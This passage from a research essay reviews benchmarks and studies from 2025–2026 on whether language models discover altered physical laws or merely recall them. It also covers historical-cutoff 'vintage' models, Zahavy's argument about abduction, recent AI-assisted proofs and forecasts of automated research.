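Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly memorise instead of reasoning, and that their answers stay close to real-world values, but the scores support a weaker claim. A model that measured the video perfectly but ignored the altered number would pass only the loosest level, and only when the factor was 5, for an average score of about 1. All the models in the table scored far higher, so they must have used the altered number much of the time, and ChatGPT-5 lost fewer than five points.

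The scores without the video are more damaging, because models could often guess a plausible speed from the kind of object and the one measurement. ChatGPT-5 scored higher without the video than with it. The altered questions also have a problem, since a model that sees an ordinary car and reads that it is 4 kilometres long has good reason to suspect a typing error. The researchers could have avoided this by telling the model to treat the stated size as correct. The models tested date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

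*InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) changes the laws governing collisions in computer-generated videos. In one altered world, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and continues at full speed, although in reality it would pass on its momentum and stop. The test shows each model a few example collisions with questions and answers, then the first frame of a new collision and a multiple-choice question about the outcome. Each altered world has a counterpart that follows the real laws, for comparison. Most of the 13 open models did worse in the altered worlds, but some scored above 90% in several of them.

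Two further checks undermine those high scores. When the researchers replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of the combinations of model and world, so the models had evidently been copying the pattern of the example answers. Several models also did well in a world where a head-on collision sets both objects spinning, but only because they wrongly predict the same spin in real collisions. An evaluator who hadn't also asked about the real world would have credited them with learning a new law.

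Commercial models had trouble when two sets of laws applied at once. Gemini 2 Flash scored 98% in a world where objects gained vertical speed by bouncing off a wall, but 11% in one where only red objects could pass through others. All the models in this study are old and most are small, so its checks are now more useful than its scores.

### Finding a law by experiment

In a harder kind of test, the model must gather its own evidence. For *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) took 12 known laws from different areas of physics, including gravitation and the refraction of light, and made 108 altered versions by changing exponents or operations. They put each version into three experimental set-ups of increasing complexity, for a total of 324 tasks. The model chooses the inputs, reads the results and eventually submits a formula. The formula counts as correct if it has the right form,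 whatever the values of its constants.

The choice of experiments matters because different laws can fit the same measurements. Suppose that moving two masses from 1 metre apart to 2 metres apart makes the force between them 5.66 times weaker, instead of 4 times weaker as in our world. A power law with an exponent of 2.5 fits this result, because 2^2.5 = 5.66. So does a screened law, which multiplies the usual inverse square by e^(−r/L) to make the force fade faster with distance, if L is about 2.9 metres. Between 1 and 2 metres the two laws never differ by more than about 3%. At 4 metres, the power law makes the force 32 times weaker than at 1 metre, and the screened law makes it 45 times weaker. A model that never tests a distance beyond 2 metres has no basis for choosing between the laws except which form is more familiar.

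GPT-5, the best of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, found a formula with the right form in 76% of tasks, including 90% of the easiest and 40% of the hardest. Models that answer without writing out their reasoning all scored below 10%. Even very slight random error in the measurements lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12–16%, but its formulas predicted almost as well as before. A tool for running code helped the weaker models but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by nearly ten points. The researchers suspect that stronger models used the tool to refine the first formula that fitted instead of looking for a better one, though they call their evidence suggestive.

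NewtonBench tasks list the relevant quantities, but in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) the model has to identify them itself. The benchmark's 22 worlds have features such as screened gravity, forces that change with time, and invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. A simulator calculates the particles' paths by numerical integration, the step-by-step method used in the pendulum example.

In each round, the model places test particles in the world. It chooses where they start, how fast they move, what charge they carry and when to observe them. The simulator then returns their positions and velocities with some random error. The model can also propose a law and have a program fit the constants. When the rounds run out, it submits the law as a short computer program, with an explanation in words.

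To pass, the model has to write a program that predicts the paths of new particles with a mean squared error below 10% of the variation in those paths. Its explanation also has to score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another language model grades it with a rubric that a human expert wrote. The explanation is required because a flexible formula can fit the data without capturing what produces them, as the two force laws above would do at short range.

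Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, and no open-weight model passed more than 9% in five attempts. The two leading models also did better when they chose their own experiments than when the experiments were random, so choosing helped them learn about the worlds. They failed most often when the important part of the world was hidden, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension.

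### When predictions are better than explanations

GPT-5.5 made by far the most accurate predictions in DiscoverPhysics, with a typical error about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, yet Claude passed more worlds. This looks like prediction without understanding, as with the orbit transformer that could not recover the force, but the average explanation scores don't establish it. Claude scored 0.61 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, a difference well within the margin of error.

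Better evidence comes from varying the number of rounds. Beyond four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't. Claude started lower and improved on both through 16 rounds. *DiscoverPhysics* interprets this as GPT-5.5 settling on a type of law early and then adjusting its constants. The benchmark's failure analysis fits that interpretation, as GPT-5.5 failed most often by never considering the right kind of law.

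The same paper summarises a related study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), by Ríos-García and colleagues, who examined records of agents' written reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, though they sometimes still reached the right answer. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, so the 26% is hard to interpret. The 68% is more worrying, although written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced a model's answer.

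Models also often miss their own mistakes. In Zhang's three worlds, 30 attempts contained an error in the rules or predictions, and in 22 of those the model reviewed its work and reported no errors.

### Results from newer models

The strongest models of autumn 2026 find altered laws more often. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from current research. For each problem, they changed the structure of a published formula and hid the result in a simulator with noise modelled on the real data. For instance, they added a term for the energy that rock absorbs as seismic waves travel through it to a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. The model starts without data and can query the simulator a limited number of times.

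A test of recall came first. Ten models in one comparison, and then all 14 in the main audit, had to write down the published formula from only a description of the inputs and the output. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 problems, and none recalled it for 46 others.

Memory helped the models recover the published part of the law but not the new part. When every model knew a problem's formula, the models recovered the published form 92% of the time, compared with 61% when no model knew it. They recovered the complete altered law 12–13% of the time in both cases. In a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form, but none found the complete altered law.

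Results varied widely between models. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those where no model could recall the published formula, while GPT-4o-mini never did. GPT-6's success therefore can't come mainly from remembering the starting formula. GPT-6 also seems better than GPT-5.4-mini at recognising a good answer. In a companion test on real data, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini often tried a better formula than the one it submitted, while GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 submitted formulas that were close to the best they had tried.

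*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares each altered law with its original in the same format. The set includes 20 historical laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. When nine models received four ready-made observations of each historical system, they found the exact formula for an average of 59% of the original laws and none of the altered ones.

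Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. But part of the gap arises because altered laws leave more to work out from the data, so even a perfectly open-minded solver would do much worse on them. Take a force that depends on two masses and a distance, in the form C × m₁^a × m₂^b × r^c. Someone who remembers Newton's law knows the three exponents and needs one observation to find C. Someone with no such memory has four unknowns and needs at least four observations to find them, plus more to check whether the form itself is wrong.

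Models score even lower when they must find the exact formula. With eight observations, GPT-6 Astra predicted new cases within the permitted error for 65% of the altered relations from recent papers. With four, it found the exact formula for about 10%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the number of observations differs, but the analysis of failures supports the same conclusion. In 48% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, the main fault was that it hadn't recovered the exact equation. Strong models tended to fit a polynomial, similar to the smooth curve through the pendulum periods.

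When the models chose their own experiments, GPT-6 Astra's rate of exact formulas on these relations rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. Each model had only three attempts at each task, so small differences between models mean little, but the weaker models clearly gained nothing from choosing their own experiments.

### Objections to altered-law tests

A model might be able to reason from an unfamiliar law and still fail because out of habit it falls back on the familiar one. In Firestone's terms, this would be a failure of performance rather than competence. Wu and colleagues' comprehension questions are one safeguard, since they test whether the model has at least understood the rule.

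SciGame includes a stronger test. In half of its tasks, the model receives a formula that contains both the original law and the altered one, with a hidden switch between them, and has to find out which applies. On the recent relations, GPT-6 Astra got over 95% right after a single experiment, whether the true law was the original or the altered one. Habit evidently didn't stop it from accepting an altered law when the formula included it. In the open version, its main difficulty was probably thinking of the right law, which is a real limitation for a scientist but a different one from rejecting the evidence.

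Another objection is that an invented world may contradict itself, as Zhang's decaying world does for the speed and height of a ball, leaving the model no correct answer to find. Zheng and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting the units of the constant to fit the changed law. If gravity weakens with r^1.5 instead of r², the gravitational constant gets new units so that the equation still yields a force. A simulator also helps, because it has to produce one definite result for every experiment. Zhao and colleagues also checked that the true formula for each world fails on data from its counterpart. Such a check would catch questions like the 20-metre fall, on which both laws give the same answer.

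Some of the supposedly new laws also closely resemble known physics. Screened gravity has the same form as the Yukawa force, which physicists have used since the 1930s to describe the attraction between particles in an atomic nucleus, and one of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics is named Yukawa. F = mv resembles motion through honey, where an object's speed is proportional to the push. A model could pass by recognising the resemblance. Evaluators can look for questions that the familiar physics would answer incorrectly. For example, the heavier of two balls of the same size sinks faster in honey, but under F = mv all objects fall at the same speed. Evaluators can also measure recall in advance, as Huang and colleagues did.

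Physicists also start from laws they remember, so recognising a familiar form isn't necessarily a defect. But if a model runs the experiments that single out one of 50 remembered force laws, its success shows that it can choose between known laws, and is little evidence about whether it could invent one. Knowing a relevant idea also isn't always enough. Astronomers inferred dark matter from its pull on visible stars, and every model's training data includes material about it, yet the best agents still struggled in the worlds with invisible matter.

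The last difficulty is marking, because most of these studies use language models as judges, and their reliability varies with the task. Zheng and colleagues' judge only checked whether two formulas were equivalent, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. The judges in SciLaws-Bench agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Zhang's two judges did much worse on free text. When they disagreed, a human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 cases in the Aristotelian world but only 2 of 12 in the F = mv world. In the decaying world, the GPT judge sometimes reported banned words that didn't appear in the response. The human checked only the disagreements, so any mistake that both judges made would have gone unnoticed.

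A model acting as judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. GPT-6 Astra marked the explanations in SciGame, including its own. A Claude model marked those in DiscoverPhysics, but it rated GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.7 at three of the four experimental budgets, which counts against simple favouritism. Evaluators can check predictions without a judge by running the submitted formula on new inputs and comparing the results with the simulator's. Explanations still need a judge, and it is probably safest to have people mark a random sample of them, including cases on which the model judges agree.

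## Answers no one could have supplied: historical cut-offs and new discoveries

In a simulated world, an examiner has already written down the law that a model has to find, but nobody knew the law Albert Einstein was looking for when he began to work on gravity in 1907. Some researchers try to put AI systems in his position by training them only on old texts, which don't contain the later answers. Others study results that nobody knew until an AI system produced them.

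### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the proposal in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* and summarises a *Nature* feature by the science writer Philip Ball on the first attempts at such tests.

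The computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues have proposed a fuller procedure called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers which one, and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The testers tell the trained system which problems puzzled scientists at the time, but try not to point out the clues that later proved important. If the system asks for an experiment that was feasible then, a team of experts supplies the result. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

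The cut-off date must be chosen carefully. Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model given everything published up to 1911 would therefore already have the main premise of general relativity, though it would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the final equations, which took Einstein four more years.

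Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity has a similar problem. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, many physicists kept the ether anyway, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel. By 1904 Lorentz had published the equations for converting positions and times between a resting and a moving observer, and Einstein derived the same equations a year later.

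A model with a 1905 cut-off could copy those equations and come close to passing a test of formal equivalence. Einstein added an interpretation. His predecessors treated the moving observer's time as a mathematical device, while he treated it as time itself and dropped the ether. Both accounts make the same predictions, so an examiner has to judge the explanation. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiments described earlier, wants evaluators to score a theory's simplicity and range as well as its accuracy, according to Zhang Jiaxin. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also judges a discovery by whether it compresses more phenomena into a simpler mathematical structure. It argues that AI work in physics has mostly been moving away from this, towards prediction without understanding.

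### Models with a historical cut-off

When it appeared, talkie was the largest of these "vintage" models, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, all in English and from before 1931. It can't take Hassabis's test because general relativity predates that cut-off. It could attempt later inventions, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests the helicopter, the photocopying process and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

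Their published experiments are more modest. One measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after the cut-off, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled out. Another tested whether vintage models could write Python, which didn't exist until decades later. Given a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

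In its most interesting success, talkie was given a cipher program that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts, a habit of making small edits could produce the same program. A two-step code would be a better test. If the encoder doubles a number and adds 5, then 10 becomes 25, and the decoder has to subtract 5 before halving. A model that reversed each operation but kept their order would halve 25 and then subtract 5, giving 7.5 instead of 10.

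Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. It tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

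### Why the failures are weak evidence

These models are tiny by current standards. The technical notes for Hla's models, *GPT-1905* and *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, report 3.29 billion parameters and training sets of about 40 billion and 22 billion tokens. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5, at least 250 times the larger of those two sets. A present-day model this small couldn't do theoretical physics research either, whatever its cut-off.

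The old text is also of poor quality because software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would spoil the experiment.

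Later knowledge can also enter through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie's makers filtered its training data for anachronisms, yet the model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also trained its conversational version using Claude models, which graded its answers and held practice conversations with it. Willison (2026), in a blog post on talkie, identifies this as another possible source of modern knowledge. Leaks don't make a failure less convincing, but a success would be very hard to trust until someone had searched the training data for its source.

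Hindsight can also leak part of the answer, though less obviously. Physicists in 1900 had hundreds of experimental results and had to work out which oddities mattered, so someone who picks out the photoelectric effect for a model has already done part of the work. Supplying Einstein's elevator thought experiment gives away even more, because thinking of it was arguably the main step. Hla also used reinforcement learning to train some versions on "contradictions", observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain. One version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, but the released checkpoint is the one where that score peaked during training, so some of the 0.58 may be luck. Hindsight can also enter through the reward, because whoever designs it knows where good reasoning about these observations should lead.

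A control would make failures more informative. Examiners could give the same model difficult problems that physicists of its period could solve, such as university examination questions from the 1890s. If it can't solve those, its failure to find relativity shows only that it is weak at physics.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the shortage of old text by testing modern models. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask the model to reconstruct the solution. The model can't find the answer by matching words, but it has still read about the discovery, probably many times. If it recognises the problem behind the new wording, it can retrieve the idea and restate it in the puzzle's terms. AInstein can show that a model connects a plain description with a known solution, which is useful in research, but not that the model could have found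 the solution before it was known.

### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models could not have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew. If he is right, a better-equipped test might also fail. The paper's title comes from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, in which a curved line jumps from experience up to a set of axioms and straight lines run down from the axioms to testable statements.

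The argument uses three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction generalises from many cases to a rule, and abduction proposes a cause or a new rule that would explain something surprising. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, and that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. But Zahavy argues that models lack a way to arrive at those assumptions.

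Zahavy argues that neither deduction nor induction could have supplied the assumptions of general relativity. Deduction has to start from assumptions, and induction had almost no errors in Newton's theory to learn from. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, about an eightieth of a degree per century more than Newton's law predicted, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet. A system rewarded for fitting data would have had little reason to rebuild the theory and would more likely have added the planet.

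In Zahavy's account, Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle by imagining bodily experience. Someone in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space feels pressed against the floor and sees released objects fall, exactly as on Earth, and Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically the same. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction. The Decoder's *language models cant spark scientific revolutions but world models might* contrasts it with ordinary abduction, in which a doctor picks the most likely of several known diseases. Zahavy accepts that language models can do the ordinary kind. But they have only words about falling and no experience of it, so Zahavy proposes connecting them to world models, which are simulated environments where a system can act and see what happens.

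### How well the premises hold

Einstein had a precisely measured coincidence to explain, so the claim that he had almost no data is too strong. Experiments had shown that a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory is consistent with this equality but doesn't explain it. Einstein called it an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law". A system that looked only for prediction errors would have missed it, but one that looked for unexplained coincidences might have noticed it.

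Zahavy also concedes that an AI system could plausibly find a conflict that troubled Einstein, between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across space, and the physics of electricity and light, which works through fields. This conflict is also an error signal, though it comes from comparing theories with each other rather than with measurements.

The mechanical part of the equivalence principle can be derived without bodily sensation. Let x be the height of a released object above the floor. On Earth, mᵢx″ = −m_g g, where mᵢ is the object's inertial mass and m_g its gravitational mass. Since the two masses are equal, x″ = −g. In an elevator accelerating upwards through empty space at a rate a, the object floats while the floor rises towards it, so x″ = −a. A system that has only symbols can detect that the two equations are identical when a equals g.

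Einstein extended the equivalence of gravity and acceleration from falling objects to everything else, including light. A beam crosses an elevator 3 metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. If the elevator accelerates at g, the floor rises about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres relative to the beam in that time, less than a third of the width of a proton. Nobody has ever felt that, and a simulator trained on video wouldn't contain it. World models might help a system think of the elevator, but the step from falling objects to light had to come from a preference for general principles.

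Another critique, *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), discusses Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. Classical physics gives each mode of vibration an average energy kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since the number of modes keeps growing with frequency, the total energy is infinite. With packets, the average becomes hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), which falls rapidly at high frequencies, so the total stays finite. When hν is ten times kT, for example, the average is about 0.0005 kT.

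No bodily experience corresponds to a packet of energy, so Planck's step is a good counterexample to the claim that such jumps need bodily experience. It is less useful against Zahavy's point about scarce data, because Planck already had a formula that fitted precise measurements and was looking for the reason it worked.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) points out that a single documented case can refute a universal "cannot", but that one case wouldn't show that models make such steps often or reliably. Whether such a case exists is still disputed. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Google's Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses with predictions that laboratory work later confirmed, and describes Zahavy's limit as debated.

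Some of Zahavy's supporting evidence is also out of date. Zahavy doubts that models could invent new physics when they struggle to work out the rules of basic arithmetic, and cites two papers from 2024. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained. They also found that newer models no longer fail at arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, the best-known task from *Reasoning or Reciting?*. These models are still far from producing a theory of gravity, but trouble with arithmetic is no longer a reason to think that they can't.

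*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides a jump into four steps: finding the default way to complete a set of data, abandoning the default when constraints rule it out, checking the new structure against later observations, and building further jumps on it. The paper tests the first two steps directly, on 14 models with 259 abstract mathematical problems. Several models gave the default where it was right and replaced it with a correct alternative where it was wrong. However, the problems stated the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a constraint and not a coincidence. Models in the altered-law tests had a similar difficulty, since they could pick the right law from a formula that included it but struggled to think of it themselves.

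Any verdict on a model's reasoning also needs a human baseline. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein, and hardly any of them were looking for a new theory of gravity. Nearly every physicist working in 1907 failed to invent general relativity, so the same failure by a model wouldn't show that it only retrieves patterns.

### Solutions that were already in print

Testing an AI on new discoveries avoids the difficulties of recreating a historical cut-off, but it is hard to be sure that a discovery is new. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had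 found published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

This was literal retrieval, and it was quite useful to mathematicians. It also shows that a problem labelled "unsolved" may already have been solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, took more precautions. They ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, had experts check the promising answers, and searched the literature. Of the 13 problems they resolved, eight already had solutions, and the model's solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

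Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without any sign that it has done so. Even a literature search that finds no earlier version cannot fully establish that a proof is new, because an earlier version may use different terms or appear as a remark in a paper on another subject. Their study does have the advantage that the number of attempts is known. When a company announces only its successes, nobody can tell how many problems its models failed to solve.

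Unnoticed borrowing may be more common where no proof is involved. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers aren't usually told to look for copying, as these experts were.

This casts some doubt on studies in which scientists rate AI ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), researchers in language processing reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On average, they rated the model's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. But reviewers can judge only whether an idea is new to them. Also, only about 200 of the model's 4,000 initial ideas on each topic were distinct.

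In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers scored the finished projects, ratings fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, erasing the AI ideas' original advantage. These studies used models from 2024, and current ones may do better. The method remains sound because carrying out an idea reveals faults that don't show in a short proposal.

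### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics offers much firmer evidence because a computer can check a proof line by line. In a commentary on Zahavy's paper, the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) lists two results from that summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the roughly 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in three pages. The conjecture states that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped a mathematician find a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

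On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In a simpler example of blow-up, a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², so y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force.

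On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that transforms vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and zero. The question was whether this also holds for bounded operators on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting that quantum mechanics uses. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

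These results are much stronger evidence against recall than the unpublished test problems, whose authors already knew the answers, because nobody had a proof that could leak. A forgotten solution, as with the Erdős problems, is also much less likely because generations of specialists had searched for one. It is therefore almost impossible that the AI recalled a complete answer.

The proofs don't refute Zahavy, who counts proving as deduction and limits the argument to the physical sciences. People had also posed these problems long before the proofs were found. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that dividing reasoning into induction, deduction and abduction doesn't suit mathematics, because none of the three alone explains where new mathematical content comes from. A proof often depends on an object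 or definition that nobody had thought of, and finding it takes more than applying rules.

### Recombination of known ideas

A new proof could still combine methods that were all in the training data. In a sense every proof does, since each step applies a rule that mathematicians already accept, so counting this against reasoning would rule out human mathematical reasoning too. The hard part is choosing the steps. If a proof has 100 steps and 50 known results could apply at each one, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sequences. That is too many to store or search blindly, so the system needs some way to tell which steps lead towards the goal.

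Sceptics usually make the narrower claim that AI systems combine existing concepts but don't replace them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes language models as interpolation machines that recombine their training data, and argues that special relativity required physicists to abandon old ideas about space and time, not recombine them. But Einstein also recombined a good deal of existing work. Lorentz's equations were published before special relativity, and general relativity uses the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the 19th century. The difference between recombining and replacing concepts is real but probably one of degree.

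An AI result from May 2026 refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan calls it a true conceptual advance, because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, but adds that it still combined ideas from the mathematical literature and made no leap like Einstein's.

A case from biology shows how much an AI system can achieve by recombining known findings. In 2025 Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It matched one that José Penadés and his colleagues had reached in the laboratory but not yet published. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. The system could not have recalled the finished hypothesis, so it must have connected the parts, though one of the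 group's earlier papers had given it a strong clue.

By the dependence standard, where the ingredients came from matters less than whether the system adjusts its argument correctly when the problem changes. Evaluators could test this on the new proofs. Mathematicians proved long ago that the Navier–Stokes equations don't blow up in two dimensions, so a system that follows its own proof should be able to identify the step that needs the third dimension. Compact operators always have invariant subspaces, so it should also be able to explain why Claude's construction fails for them. A system that offered the same argument for the changed problem would be reusing a template, even if its first proof was original.

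### Who found the Navier–Stokes method

The independence of the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had unpublished work on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work, and OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) report both accounts.

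Information could have reached the agents in several ways. A company might train a model on users' prompts, agents might find a document during their run, or a person who has heard a rumour might tell the agents which approach to try. OpenAI's statements cover the prompts and the unpublished work itself, but someone can learn from a rumour that a method is promising without seeing the proof. Both sides could be accurate about what they know and still disagree about credit.

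Even a short hint can save a lot of work. If a team has 100 plausible approaches and only one succeeds, it will try about 50 on average before finding the right one, while a team that hears which one works can start there. Independent experts could look for such a hint by examining the agents' instructions, when the method first appeared in their records, and the dates of the model's training data. The finished proof can't show whether there was a hint, since two groups may arrive at the same method separately.

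Whether OpenAI received a hint matters less for the question of reasoning. A hint would reduce the credit its agents deserve for choosing the approach, but they still had to work out an argument that passes a computer check, and a rumour doesn't contain one. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can occur without any outside force. Terence Tao (November 2026) describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. This proof is harder to use as evidence about AI alone, because readers can't tell from it which ideas came from the mathematicians.

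### Discoveries and facts seen once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches novelty statistically, starting from the Good–Turing estimate of how much a sample has missed. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 mentions of facts, and 200 of them are of facts that appear only once. The chance that the next mention will be of a new fact is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A high share of facts seen only once suggests that many more remain unseen.

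Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to explain hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data must assign some probability to statements it has never seen. In their theory, false statements vastly outnumber the unseen true ones and the model can't tell them apart from the data, so nearly all of its new statements are false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* points out that, under the same assumptions, any learning method has essentially no chance of making a discovery.

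The paper therefore adds a frontier, a set of conjectures that the data make more plausible than noise but do not settle. Discoveries and hallucinations both come from asserting these conjectures, and the ratio between them is bounded. For example, if each conjecture has between a 5% and a 25% chance of being true, a model that asserts them will make, on average, between 3 and 19 false statements for every discovery. A model that never went beyond its data would avoid those false statements but discover nothing.

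The theory gives a reason to expect novelty and error together. It doesn't trace any particular discovery to a particular fact, and it applies to what a model asserts before anyone checks it. If a model proposes 20 proofs and one is valid, a proof checker can discard the other 19 in minutes. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) describes software that now catches errors which would once have taken people months to find. In physics or biology, discarding 19 wrong hypotheses may take 19 experiments, so the same error rate creates far more work there.

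## What the distinction implies for forecasts of automated research

Many people now forecast when AI systems will do research with little or no human help. Most of these forecasts concern research on AI itself, because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, could speed up progress in other fields too. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The data behind forecasts like this come mainly from benchmarks, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice.

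### From test scores to automated research

A forecaster who starts from benchmark scores needs three premises to reach a conclusion about research:

1. The problems in the test are a fair sample of the tasks that make up research.
2. A system that does well on them will do about as well on research tasks that nobody has tested.
3. Scores will keep rising as they have so far.
4. So AI systems will soon be able to do most research.

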